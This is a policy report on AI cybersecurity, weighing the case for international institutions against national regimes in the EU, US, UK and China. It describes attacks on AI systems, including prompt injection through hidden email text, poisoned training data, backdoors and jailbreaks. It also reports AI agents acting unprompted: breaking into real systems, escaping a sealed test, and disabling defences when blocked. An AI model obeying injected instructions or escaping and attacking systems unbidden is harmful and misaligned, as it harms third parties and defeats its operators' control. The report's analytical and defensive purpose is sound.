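# International institutions for AI cybersecurity and their relation to national regimes

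## What AI security, a cybersecurity regime and a formal institution are

International institutions for AI cybersecurity are standing arrangements through which states cooperate to protect artificial intelligence systems from attack and to prevent people from using them to attack others. They range from organisations with a headquarters and inspectors to little more than a technical standard and the committee that revises it. All of them build on much older national arrangements. Governments have spent decades building agencies, laws and emergency teams to protect computers, and an AI system is, among other things, software running on computers. AI gives attackers a new target to steal or tamper with and a new tool for breaking into other systems. AI systems have also carried out intrusions that no person ordered.

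### AI security

AI security has no settled meaning. Some people use the term for protecting AI systems from cyberattack and others for the effects of advanced AI on national security, according to *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), an agenda based on interviews and a workshop with specialists. Its own definition covers most of the overlap between AI and cybersecurity, including using AI for defence and containing AI systems that might act against their operators. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) defines the term more narrowly, as an AI system's resilience against intentional attacks on its data, algorithms or operations. A working definition between the two, which fits what governments are trying to do, is protecting AI systems from attack and preventing people from using them to attack others.

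Lin and colleagues separate security from safety by intent, and explain why using the example of a message sent over a noisy line. The sender can attach a checksum, a short number computed from the text, so that the receiver notices if noise has garbled a few letters. But an eavesdropper who changes the text on purpose can compute a new checksum to match. To stop her, the sender needs a code that depends on a secret key. Defences against accidents often do nothing against an opponent. For Lin and colleagues, a security problem involves an asset worth having, an adversary who wants to take or damage it, and a vulnerability, meaning a weakness the adversary could exploit.

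An attack on an AI system is a deliberate attempt to steal it, corrupt it, hijack it or stop it working. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, is the fullest catalogue of attack techniques and sorts them by what the attacker wants and what they can control.

Theft mostly concerns a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model without paying for the training, which is very expensive for a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time). A thief can break into the developer's network or recruit an employee. A slower method is to send the model many questions and reconstruct it from the answers. Vassilev and colleagues report that exact reconstruction is impossible this way and that even building a working equivalent generally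 takes too much computation to be practical. Researchers have recovered one layer of some commercial language models, but a thief who wants a full copy needs the weights file.

Poisoning happens earlier, when developers collect training text from an enormous number of websites, where an attacker can plant material. Some training datasets circulate as lists of web addresses, so an attacker can buy a few of the listed domains and replace the pages' contents. The planted material may give the model a backdoor, so that it behaves normally until it receives a particular word or phrase. Vassilev and colleagues think such attacks may be practical, since the attacker may need to control only a small part of the data. An attacker can also publish a trained model that already has a backdoor, and researchers have found that some backdoors survive further training by the people who download the model.

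Hidden instructions work because a language model receives its orders and the material it is to work on through the same channel, as text, and cannot reliably tell them apart. If an assistant reads an email that contains a command to forward certain messages to a stranger, it may do so. It may even send the same email to everyone in the address book, like a computer worm. The attacker is a third party who never logs in to the system, and the person harmed is often its legitimate user. Existing defences are partial, and Vassilev and colleagues suggest that designers build systems on the assumption that some of these attacks will succeed.

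Sabotage means making the system fail or become useless. An attacker can do this by wrecking the servers, as with any other software. Sometimes an attacker can also do it with text alone, by planting an instruction that makes the model do a long, pointless task before every answer or tells it that it may not use its search tool.

Misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system by a person or state to harm others. The system itself may be working as intended. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel et al., 2026) cites two cases. In one, a suspected Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in an espionage campaign against roughly thirty targets. In the other, a lone operator used Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to compromise several Mexican government bodies.

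Attack and misuse overlap. Developers train most commercial models to refuse requests for malware, so a criminal may have to trick the model first, which is known as a jailbreak. Vassilev and colleagues count that as an attack on the system in its own right. With an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download and run, the criminal can train the model to stop refusing. A company that hosts a model can respond to misuse by closing the user's account, but nobody can recall weights that have already been downloaded.

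Sometimes an AI agent does damage that its operator never sought, which fits neither heading. An AI agent is a program that runs a model in a loop and lets it act through tools, for instance by browsing the web or executing code. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Chocron and colleagues class such damage as unintentional harm and list several causes, including a badly specified task and intermediate goals that the operator never set. In this report, "unprompted agent behaviour" means the part of this harm that concerns security, where an agent attacks a system though no person told it to.

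Specialists disagree about whether AI security includes attacks that an AI system carries out without anyone directing it. Vassilev and colleagues leave out failures that involve no adversary. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) treats cyberattacks and loss of control as separate categories of risk, the first under malicious use and the second under malfunctions. Gekker and colleagues include undirected attacks, and point out that most work on AI systems as attackers is useful whether or not somebody is directing them. Their argument is the better one for incident response, because the owner of a server under attack has to contain the same intrusion whatever caused it, and probably cannot tell the cause at the time. Prevention does depend on the cause, since the threat of prison may deter a criminal but will not prevent an attack that results from a badly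 built test.

The boundary with misuse is also blurred. In a scenario written for the study *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), a user asks an AI system to "generate money quickly", and it hacks hundreds of bank accounts, which the user did not ask for. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) offers a rule borrowed from the law on principals and agents, under which the person who delegates a task stays responsible for whatever was foreseeable. The rule is sensible, but what counts as foreseeable changes over time. Gekker and colleagues cite research in which agents on harmless tasks exploited vulnerabilities and disabled defences when they were blocked. As such findings accumulate, operators will find it harder to claim that they could not have foreseen this behaviour.

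### Four invented cases

A hospital uses an AI assistant to sort its email. Someone emails the hospital an instruction, in white text on a white background, to forward the day's referral letters to an outside address, and the assistant forwards them. The sender is the attacker, and the victims are the hospital and the patients whose letters were forwarded, while the clerk who runs the inbox has done nothing wrong.

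An engineer copies the weights of an unreleased model and sells them to a foreign intelligence service. In this theft, the engineer and the buyer are the attackers and the developer is the victim. Six months later, the buyer uses the model to break into a power company. This second attack is misuse, and its victim is the power company, which had no say in how the developer secured the model.

When a criminal uses a chatbot to help write ransomware, the criminal is the attacker and the victims are the firms whose files the ransomware locks. The chatbot's developer is neither attacker nor victim, unless the criminal had to jailbreak the model, which is also an attack on the developer's system.

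A company tests an AI agent's hacking skills in a sealed environment, and the agent escapes to the internet and breaks into another firm's server. The other firm is the victim. There is no attacker in the ordinary sense, because no person intended the break-in. The testing company operated the agent and may well owe compensation, but calling it the attacker would treat carelessness as deliberate crime.

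### The parts of a national cybersecurity regime

A cybersecurity regime is the set of laws, agencies, technical teams and duties through which a country or region protects its computer systems. The details vary a good deal, but most developed regimes have these parts:

- A lead agency advises government and industry, publishes guidance and coordinates the response to serious attacks. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre is an example.
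- Computer security incident response teams, or CSIRTs, receive reports of attacks, help the victims contain them and warn others who may be next.
- Duties on critical infrastructure require the operators of services such as power grids, hospitals and banks to manage their security risks and to report serious incidents, often within a fixed time.
- Product rules set security requirements for hardware and software on the market. They may call for a conformity assessment, in which a qualified body checks that the product meets a standard.
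- Criminal law makes it an offence to break into a computer or damage its data, and gives police and prosecutors the means to pursue whoever did it.
- Intelligence services watch foreign hackers and pass warnings to defenders. Many of them also break into other countries' systems, which gives them a reason to keep some vulnerabilities to themselves.

Governments designed most of this with human attackers and conventional software in mind, and it fits some of the four cases better than others. The hospital probably has a duty to report and a CSIRT to call. Police can pursue the engineer and the ransomware writer if they are within reach. If an escaped agent breaks into a computer, the victim's CSIRT can help to stop the intrusion, but a prosecutor may have nobody to charge, because the offence usually requires that a person acted intentionally.

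### Formal institutions

A formal institution is a standing arrangement with a written mandate, defined members and agreed procedures. A useful description of one includes the subjects its mandate covers, its members, what they have promised to do, the staff it employs, and the consequences when a member breaks a promise. Those consequences may be inspection, loss of benefits, or only embarrassment in front of the other members.

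The Institute for Law and AI's literature review, *International AI Institutions*, uses "institution" broadly. The term covers organisations with a founding document, such as the World Health Organization, small treaty secretariats, such as the unit that supports the Biological Weapons Convention, and informal groupings like the G7, which has no charter or permanent staff. The G7 would not meet the definition above, but it can still be useful because clubs of like-minded states often agree on policy faster than large organisations do.

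A formal institution's rules can be voluntary or legally binding. The Codex Alimentarius Commission, which writes international food standards, has a mandate, member governments, a secretariat and a set procedure for adopting texts, but governments do not have to follow the texts it adopts. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), by contrast, carries out inspections under binding agreements. States without nuclear weapons that have joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty must accept safeguards on their nuclear material, and the agency can report violators to the UN Security Council.

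The contrast is weaker in practice. Under World Trade Organization rules, a national food regulation is presumed lawful if it conforms to Codex standards, so a separate treaty gives these voluntary standards legal weight. The IAEA's authority also depends heavily on treaties outside its own statute. States can also bind themselves without first creating an organisation. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade governed its parties' trade for nearly half a century before they founded the World Trade Organization.

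### What an international institution can do

*International AI Institutions* sorts 49 proposals for new AI bodies into seven models by the work each body would do. The last column of the table below applies each model to AI security.

| Model | Existing example | Possible task in AI security |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific consensus-building | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change | Assess how much AI helps attackers |
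| Political consensus-building and norm-setting | OECD, G7 | Agree which targets states should leave alone |
| Coordination of policy and regulation | International Civil Aviation Organization | Align security standards and certificates |
| Enforcement of standards or restrictions | IAEA safeguards | Inspect developers or data centres |
| Stabilisation and emergency response | Financial Stability Board | Pass on warnings and coordinate responses to incidents |
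| International joint research | CERN, the European physics laboratory | Develop tests and defences together |
| Distribution of benefits and access | Gavi, the vaccine alliance | Give poorer states defensive tools |

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho et al., 2023) uses a different grouping, which combines eight functions into four institutions. It divides rule-making into setting standards, helping states apply them, monitoring compliance and controlling inputs such as computing power. This division is useful because a state might welcome help with a standard but still refuse inspections.

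Both lists come from writing about AI in general, which pays relatively little attention to emergency response. None of the eight functions covers it. The Institute for Law and AI's review includes a model for it, but found relatively few proposals of that kind and a great many for enforcement bodies like the IAEA. Yet a CSIRT's daily work is receiving reports, warning others and helping victims, and all four invented victims would need this part of a national regime soonest.

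## The argument for international institutions and the objections to it

The case for an international institution on AI security usually comes down to four premises:

1. Attacks on AI systems, and attacks that people carry out with AI, cross borders.
2. Weak security in one country puts people in other countries at risk.
3. States and firms bear only part of that risk, so they spend too little on reducing it.
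4. An international institution can correct this at an acceptable cost.

Few governments deny that attacks cross borders. The serious disputes are over whether national law could handle the problem alone and whether an international institution would do more good than harm.

### Attacks across borders

Cyberattacks crossed borders long before attackers had AI. In 2017, a worm (a program that copies itself from machine to machine) disrupted hospitals across England and reached more than 200,000 computer systems worldwide before a researcher found a way to switch it off. Weeks later, a second program, which investigators traced to a Russia-backed group, did even more damage to companies and governments. *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026), an essay from the British foreign-policy institute Chatham House, describes both cases. AI agents have since crossed borders too. In September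 2026, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an agent built by the American company OpenAI had got into a government database of health statistics, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

The best recent evidence on deliberate attacks comes from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which on 24 November 2026 reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that use AI, with victims in several sectors. According to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), the attackers use software that lets an AI agent work through an intrusion largely by itself. Its designers meant it for security testers, who attack a client's systems with permission to find the weak points. Attackers run it on cheap open models, or on commercial models reached through illegal resellers. One such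 tool was reportedly behind a breach of the European Commission in October, and the FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use it. These tools work faster than people, search exhaustively and cost little to run. They are also noisy, so defenders can detect them easily, though the NCSC warns that later versions may be stealthier.

Martin does not say how many attacks there were, so the size of the rise is hard to judge. The rise is also very recent. Three weeks earlier, Martin (2026) had reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that software makers were fixing vulnerabilities at an extraordinary rate, but that experts had not yet seen attackers exploit them at the same rate.

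The NCSC also reported that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel", and that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen, which weakens the case for basing a new institution on this threat. Similarly, Microsoft had published a fix two months before the 2017 worm attack. Companies can update their software and delete old access keys without a treaty. This evidence suggests that most of the defence can happen within each country, even though the attacks cross borders.

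One reply is that the finding describes a single autumn, and that the models are improving quickly. A week after the NCSC published it, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported that two OpenAI models had broken into a hardened simulation of a company network without human help. In April, the best models in its tests had only broken into a small, weakly defended network, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The testers had switched off the models' safeguards, and the simulated company had no human defenders, as Zorz (2026) points out in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*. The result is therefore weak evidence of how the models would fare against a well-staffed company, but it suggests that the best models can already do more than the attackers in the NCSC's account have done with theirs.

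Attackers may soon have models this good. RUSI, a British defence institute, expects the ability to find vulnerabilities with AI to spread, and notes that a Chinese company, 360 Digital Security Group, has reported significant progress with its own system. If RUSI is right, good practice will remain necessary but may stop a smaller share of attacks than it did in November.

### Harm to people in other countries

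The hypothetical theft in the previous section, in which a foreign intelligence service buys a stolen model and uses it against a power company, is the clearest case of one party's weak security harming another. Careless testing can also harm others. During security evaluations in the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems whose owners had not agreed to take part (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*).

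Ordinary organisations also endanger each other, because attackers use one victim's machines or software to reach the next. The second attack of 2017 spread through an update to a Ukrainian accounting program and stopped work at companies on other continents. AI probably makes this worse. In an earlier forecast, the NCSC said that by 2027 AI tools would almost certainly increase the volume of attacks on systems without the latest security fixes.

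A sceptic can answer that an attack succeeds only if the victim's defences are also weak. In most of the summer's test incidents, the models got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed credentials, and better security practices by the victims might have kept them out. Lawyers and economists assign the duty to prevent a harm to the party that could have avoided it at the lowest cost. For much everyday cybercrime, that party is the victim, who can install software updates.

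The developer of a frontier model is surely best placed to prevent the harm that theft of its weights could cause. Guarding one file in a few buildings costs far less than preparing every power company in the world for an attacker who has the model. The same reasoning applies to the maker of a widely used program, who can fix a flaw once for all its customers. Poor security at AI developers and large software suppliers therefore provides the strongest justification for outside pressure. The case for international rules on how a hospital in another country manages its passwords is much weaker.

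### Why firms and governments might spend too little

Suppose a developer can spend 20 on security to cut the chance of weight theft by 10 percentage points. A theft would cost the developer 100 and other people 400. The developer's expected gain is a tenth of 100, or 10, so it declines to spend the 20. Everyone together would gain a tenth of 500, or 50, which is 30 more than the security costs. Economists call the 400 an externality, a cost that one party's decision imposes on others.

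This shows a need for regulation, but not yet for international regulation. The firm's own government could require the spending, and would have reason to if enough of the victims were its own residents. Suppose that only 50 of the 400 falls on other people in the firm's country:

| Whose losses count | Cost of a theft | Expected gain | Worth spending 20? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The firm's | 100 | 10 | No |
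| The firm's country's | 150 | 15 | No |
| Everyone's | 500 | 50 | Yes |

Here even a conscientious government that considered only its own residents would leave the firm alone. If the other residents' share of the harm rises to 100, the country breaks even, and above that it has a selfish reason to act without help from abroad. With these numbers, international pressure is necessary only when more than three quarters of the harm to others falls outside the firm's country. Nobody knows the real proportion for a stolen frontier model. The proportion is probably lower for a large country such as the United States, which has many potential victims, than for a small country that hosts a developer.

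The evidence that organisations underspend on security is fairly good, though it comes mostly from outside the AI industry. *NCSC annual review* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, as saying at the review's launch, "For decades we have collectively got away with tech on the cheap." The agency's own announcement, *Cyber chief* (NCSC, 2026), calls for urgent investment. But Horne was speaking of British organisations in general, and many of those had put themselves at risk as well as others. An organisation that neglects its own security may be short of money or may not understand the risk, so advice and subsidies might help it more than rules designed to make it protect others.

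Frontier developers look different because they stand to lose so much from a theft that they already have strong reasons to guard their weights. If the firm in the example stood to lose 250 itself instead of 100, its expected gain from buying the security would be 25. It would then buy the security unprompted, even if it ignored the 400 that others stand to lose.

Suppose that spending a further 20 on security would cut the chance of theft by another 5 points. The firm would gain only 12.5 and so would decline, although everyone together would gain 32.5. A firm with a lot to lose will have good security, but it may still have less than the rest of the world would want. The size of any shortfall is an empirical question that outsiders can hardly answer, because firms have good reason to keep the details of their defences secret.

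Developers also have less incentive to prevent other kinds of harm. A developer whose model helps a stranger write ransomware, or whose test agent escapes into another company's server, damages its reputation and perhaps loses a lawsuit, but it keeps its main asset, the weights. Strong protection of the weights is therefore poor evidence that a firm takes equal care to prevent misuse or contain its own agents.

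### What an institution could correct, and at what cost

An institution is worthwhile only if its benefits exceed its drawbacks. In the original example, the world gains 30 from the extra security, so an institution whose drawbacks exceeded 30 would be a waste. Salaries and meetings would be a small part of the drawbacks. Critics worry more about who takes part, what information they share and how long the process takes.

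The states whose participation would matter most also run some of the most capable hacking operations. A government might include spies among the inspectors it sends to a foreign laboratory. If members report unpatched vulnerabilities to a common office, any of them could exploit a flaw before the vendor fixes it. No procedure removes this conflict of interest, and joining an institution is unlikely to stop rivals from spying on each other.

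Rival states can still cooperate on things that would be of little use to a spy, such as a published security standard or an agreed definition of an AI incident. They also share some fears, because a criminal gang with a capable open model is a problem for China as well as for Britain. Martin's September article cites concern about AI-enabled hacking from the chair of the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the world's financial system, and from China's top intelligence official.

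Secrets shared among friendly governments can still leak. The 2017 worm exploited a flaw that America's National Security Agency had discovered and kept to itself, until somebody obtained the agency's tools and published them. If one of the best-funded intelligence agencies could not keep that secret, an office with dozens of member governments would probably do worse. In the example, each percentage point added to the chance of theft adds 5 to the world's expected loss. If requiring a firm to describe its defences to an international body raised the chance of theft by 6 points, the whole gain of 30 would be lost.

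The sensible response is to limit what members share and with whom. Warnings about a flaw can go to a small trusted group before a fix exists, and to everyone afterwards. The drawback is that the states outside the group often have the weakest defences.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the Security Council on 24 November 2026 that AI was reshaping security faster than current institutions could adapt, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He meant this as a reason to build better institutions, but it can equally serve as an argument against trying. AISI's tests went from a weakly defended network to a hardened one in about eight months, and a treaty that listed dangerous capabilities in April would have needed revision before most parliaments had ratified it.

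States can avoid some of this delay by agreeing once on a body and its procedures, then letting its technical staff revise the details. Emergency teams already work this way and need no new agreement for each new kind of attack. But governments that object to global governance fear a body that can rewrite its own rules, so the faster arrangement is also harder for them to accept.

If, as the NCSC found, basic measures stop nearly all current attacks, an institution could do much of the available good by helping organisations to adopt them. This would require no inspections and carry little risk of leaks, because good practice involves no secrets. Guidance alone would add very little, since the NCSC already publishes its advice and organisations still leave access keys exposed. Many of them lack trained staff and a budget, or a regulator that insists on good practice, and an international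 body would have to supply or encourage these to be worth its cost. The November attacks are a weak argument for a more ambitious institution, so supporters of inspections have to rely on what AISI's test suggests may come next.

### The Security Council meeting of 23 September 2026

Governments debated this publicly when France, as president of the UN Security Council, convened a meeting on frontier AI. According to the Center on International Cooperation, it was the Council's first meeting devoted to safety risks from increasingly capable AI systems. France justified the subject by arguing that AI makes dangerous cyber, biological and chemical expertise easier to obtain.

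Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, told UN members that they faced a threat that "none can contain alone" (BNN Bloomberg, *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*, 2026). He asked for a common definition of AI incidents, a shared mechanism for reporting them, and international agreements to promote AI that is safe by design.

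Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports proposals from the chief executives of two AI companies. Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted common standards for measuring frontier models' capabilities and risks, a fast system for reporting and classifying incidents, and secure channels through which governments, infrastructure operators and technical experts could share new vulnerabilities. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also proposed common testing standards, a notification system for incidents that matter to global security, and ways for states to verify each other's commitments.

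All three wanted some way of reporting incidents across borders, which is the closest they come to a common programme. Their other proposals would require very different things of states. Altman's vulnerability channels would work only among governments that trust each other with secrets, whereas verification is for governments that do not trust each other. Both executives also have a commercial interest in common rules, which would bind their competitors too. That is a reason to examine the details of their proposals, but it does not make the proposals wrong.

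Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents broke into in July, suggested that developers should have to share the full records of what their agents did. He also warned about an "asymmetry of powerful AI" between attackers and defenders and between a few countries and the rest, and recommended open-source tools as part of the remedy.

ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, responded that worries about controlling AI were no reason to pause its development or constrain it with new structures of global governance. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for cooperation among all countries. He warned against cliques that force others to take sides and against unnamed major powers that seek "digital hegemony".

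### The American, Chinese and middle-power positions

American officials are open to some of what the speakers asked for. Kratsios warned that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", which leaves room for dialogue itself. At home, President Trump had signed an executive order in June asking developers to let government agencies test their models before release. The administration disputes that an international body's benefits would outweigh its drawbacks. Kratsios argued that the technology's benefits are too large to delay, and offered to share them with allies and partners.

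The United States also has self-interested reasons for its position. It has the leading AI companies, so international limits on frontier models would fall mainly on its own industry, and foreign inspectors would visit its laboratories. As the spending example suggests, it also has more reason than most countries to think that national law is enough. Its position is weakest where people outside its borders are concerned, because an offer to share benefits puts the United States under no obligation to an Australian ministry whose database an American AI agent has entered.

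China prefers arrangements that include everyone, and Fu repeated the call for unity at a second Council debate in November, according to People's Daily Online's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026). In September he had argued that AI should be "a shared asset for all humanity", and that countries should be free to choose their technology and should promote open-source models, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). These positions suit China's interests, because its companies release many open-source models and a group of American allies that set security rules could shut them out of foreign markets.

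One objection to the emphasis on open models is the NCSC's finding that attackers run their tools on them. Delangue answers that defenders need open models too, especially defenders who cannot get the best American models. Dave Chismon, one of the NCSC's technical chiefs, argues that AI will help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because automated defences are not yet mature enough for organisations to rely on.

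Russia would leave more of the work to individual states than China would. *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026), a Chinese-language account of the September meeting, reports the Russian envoy's view that each state should decide its own controls and that any talks should be between governments and proceed by consensus, which would give every participant a veto.

Middle powers, states such as Britain and Japan that have capable agencies but do not lead in frontier AI, have the strongest reasons to want an institution because they are exposed to other countries' models and control very few of them. France urged the Council to regulate AI as the world once had to regulate the atom. Britain said it would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a single set of global standards, an effort it has since named the Manchester Compact. Liberia, a much smaller state, argued that the Council could not wait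 for a total collapse before organising collective defences, but also warned against over-regulation.

Chatham House sees two options for middle powers. One is to align with the United States or China, offering data, energy or favourable treatment in return for access to that side's AI. Chatham House takes this option seriously because the next big advance in hacking ability is unlikely to come from any other country. But alignment does not guarantee access to the best model in a crisis, as many governments learned when Anthropic gave its Claude Mythos model only to selected organisations. Some countries would also find that degree of dependence unacceptable.

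The essay instead prefers that middle powers coordinate. They already have a loose network for sharing information about AI risks, whose members include the EU, Britain, Kenya and Japan. Chatham House wants to equip it for crises by adding exchanges of threat information and support for cross-border response teams. It also wants these countries to bargain with AI companies as a bloc, since the companies need customers who trust them and would themselves suffer from a general disruption. Countries such as Switzerland and Singapore could host private emergency channels in case the revived US-China talks stall.

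The proposals for crisis response are the most convincing, because they need neither superpower's permission and build on work that national agencies already do together. Bargaining for access to models is more doubtful. A bloc of customers can ask a company for access, but the company's interest in keeping their trust will matter little if the American government forbids it to agree. Lack of access is less serious against the intrusions that the NCSC described in November, since middle powers can mostly defend themselves from those with updates and competent staff. If attackers used models like the two that AISI tested, middle powers would want access to something comparable, and at present they have no assured way to get it.

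## How national and regional cybersecurity law covers AI systems

A government needs legal authority to make AI developers adopt security measures they would not choose themselves. As of December 2026, the European Union has a law that grants this authority for the largest models. California requires large developers to publish their security practices and follow them. The US federal government and Britain have no general equivalent, and China regulates the networks that AI runs on more closely than the models.

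A law may protect the model's weights, the training infrastructure (the servers, data and software used to make the model) or the product that customers use. It may bind the developer, which makes the model, or the deployer, which uses an AI system in its own work, as the hospital with the email assistant did.

### The European Union

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, contains two security duties. Article 55 covers general-purpose models "with systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model falls into this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must test the model, reduce the systemic risks it finds, report serious incidents, and provide adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The Act's preamble mentions theft and securing weights. Article 55 imposes the most direct duty to guard weights in any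 of the four jurisdictions.

The Act does not define "adequate". A voluntary Code of Practice adds some detail, for instance by having each signatory state which kinds of attacker its defences should stop. The preamble to the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, describes such codes as having limited legal effect. Developers may rely on a code that the Commission has found adequate, but following it creates no legal presumption that they comply.

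Article 55 has applied since August 2025. The European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce it since August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Omnibus did not change these dates.

The Act is less clear about unreleased models. It exempts research and development before a model goes on the market, but its preamble refers to protecting a model throughout its life. A developer whose unreleased weights were stolen could argue that the duty had not yet begun, and no court has settled the question.

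Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that help run a power grid or select job applicants, to withstand attacks including poisoned training data and manipulated inputs. This duty was due to start in August 2026. The AI Omnibus postponed it to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices, because the technical standards and the national authorities were not ready. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* notes that the postponement applies only to the chapter on high-risk systems.

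The Omnibus also clarified a grace period, under which a manufacturer that has sold one unit of a high-risk system before the new date can keep selling the same type without further certification until it significantly changes the design. This makes less sense for security than for lift safety, because attackers find new ways into old designs, while the risks of an unchanged lift stay much the same. However, the EU's product law will cover some of these systems separately.

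The Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for hardware and software sold in the EU. Manufacturers have had to report vulnerabilities and security incidents under it since 11 September 2026 (Woollacott 2026, *Cyber Resilience Act*). The main requirements start on 11 December 2027, according to Cyber Exchange's *From Across the Channel*, and national market surveillance authorities will enforce them. The Act covers AI programs that customers install, but mostly not access to models that stay on the developer's own servers, which is how companies sell most frontier models.

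The fourth law, NIS2, is a directive on the security of organisations in listed sectors, including energy, health, banking, cloud computing and data centres. These organisations must manage their security risks, and national authorities can fine the most important of them up to €10 million or 2% of turnover. AI development is not a listed sector. A developer that sells access to its models over the internet may count as a cloud provider, but otherwise the directive may affect it only through the company that hosts its servers.

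NIS2 is a directive, so it takes effect through national legislation. Member states had until October 2024 to adopt theirs, but some missed the deadline. Ireland's government approved publication of its bill only in 2026, according to Irish Legal News' *National Cyber Security Bill 2026 published*. The Commission has also proposed amendments to NIS2 that were still under negotiation when the Omnibus took effect.

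For the hospital in the first section, NIS2 matters more than the AI Act. NIS2 already requires a large hospital to manage the risks of the software it uses, including an assistant that follows instructions from strangers. An email sorter is probably not a high-risk system under the AI Act, so Article 15 would not protect the patients even in 2028.

### The United States

No US federal law imposes a general duty on AI developers to secure their models. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) can issue binding orders to civilian federal agencies, but it mainly advises private companies. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes guidance, such as Vassilev and colleagues' catalogue of attacks on AI systems, but cannot enforce it. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a part of NIST that was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, tests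 models by agreement with their developers.

President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers of the largest models to tell the US government how they protected their model weights, but it did not require them to meet any particular security standard. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Other federal laws apply to AI security in limited ways. Hospitals, banks and electricity companies must follow their sectors' security rules when they deploy AI. The Federal Trade Commission can pursue a company that deceives customers about its security. Export controls can restrict who receives a model, but they do not set rules for how the developer protects it. The laws on economic espionage and computer intrusion punish offenders but do not require potential victims to secure their systems.

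California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the closest equivalent to Article 55 of the EU AI Act. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must publish a framework that covers, among other things, how they secure unreleased model weights. If a developer violates its own framework, only the state's attorney general can seek a civil penalty, which can be up to $1 million per violation.

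California judges each AI developer against a security standard that the developer writes itself. This lets security practices change as quickly as attacks do, but a firm that promises little can comply easily. Outsiders also cannot fully check a developer's promises, because the law lets developers black out passages to protect their security.

The law's definition of an incident is even weaker. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) points out that the theft of weights counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death, injury or property damage. A developer can see that someone has copied the weights but usually can't see what the thief does with them, so the duty to report depends on facts the developer is unlikely to have.

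SB 53 also faces federal opposition. An executive order of December 2025 told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The order cannot repeal a state law by itself, but a judge could strike down SB 53 or Congress could override it, and no comparable federal duty would remain.

### Britain

Britain's two best-known bodies in this field, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and the AI Security Institute (AISI), are not regulators. The NCSC, part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, can only advise organisations, and AISI needs developers' agreement to test their models. A government code of practice on AI security, published in January 2025, is voluntary.

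Britain's binding rules are the Network and Information Systems (NIS) Regulations of 2018, adopted under an earlier EU directive. They cover essential services such as energy and health, along with cloud providers, search engines and online marketplaces. Different regulators supervise different sectors and can impose fines of up to £17 million.

A bill before Parliament since November 2025 would extend these regulations to data centres, companies that manage other firms' computer systems, and suppliers that regulators designate as critical. *The UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill* (Shelby, 2026) calls it the most significant reform of British cybersecurity law in nearly a decade. Ministers were still amending it in late October 2026. Even after it passes, most of its duties will need secondary legislation before they take effect, according to Gowling WLG's *Regulating data centres*.

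It is unclear whether the bill covers AI developers, since it was not written with them in mind. In the UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026), Baroness Kidron proposed adding "an AI product or service" to the definition of a regulated digital service. She said she wanted to find out whether the definition already included chatbots. Lord Birt sought to add software makers. MLex's *Tech suppliers tied to ‘hostile states’ face UK block* (2026) reports another proposal that summer, which would have required regulated AI services to prove that they cannot carry out or support attacks on critical infrastructure. No developer could prove this about a general-purpose model, because testers often find ways around a model's refusals.

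The government then tabled its own amendment on 19 October. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* presents it as a way to learn how AI security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring, with consultation and detailed rules to follow. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads the clause as giving ministers very broad discretion to inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world.

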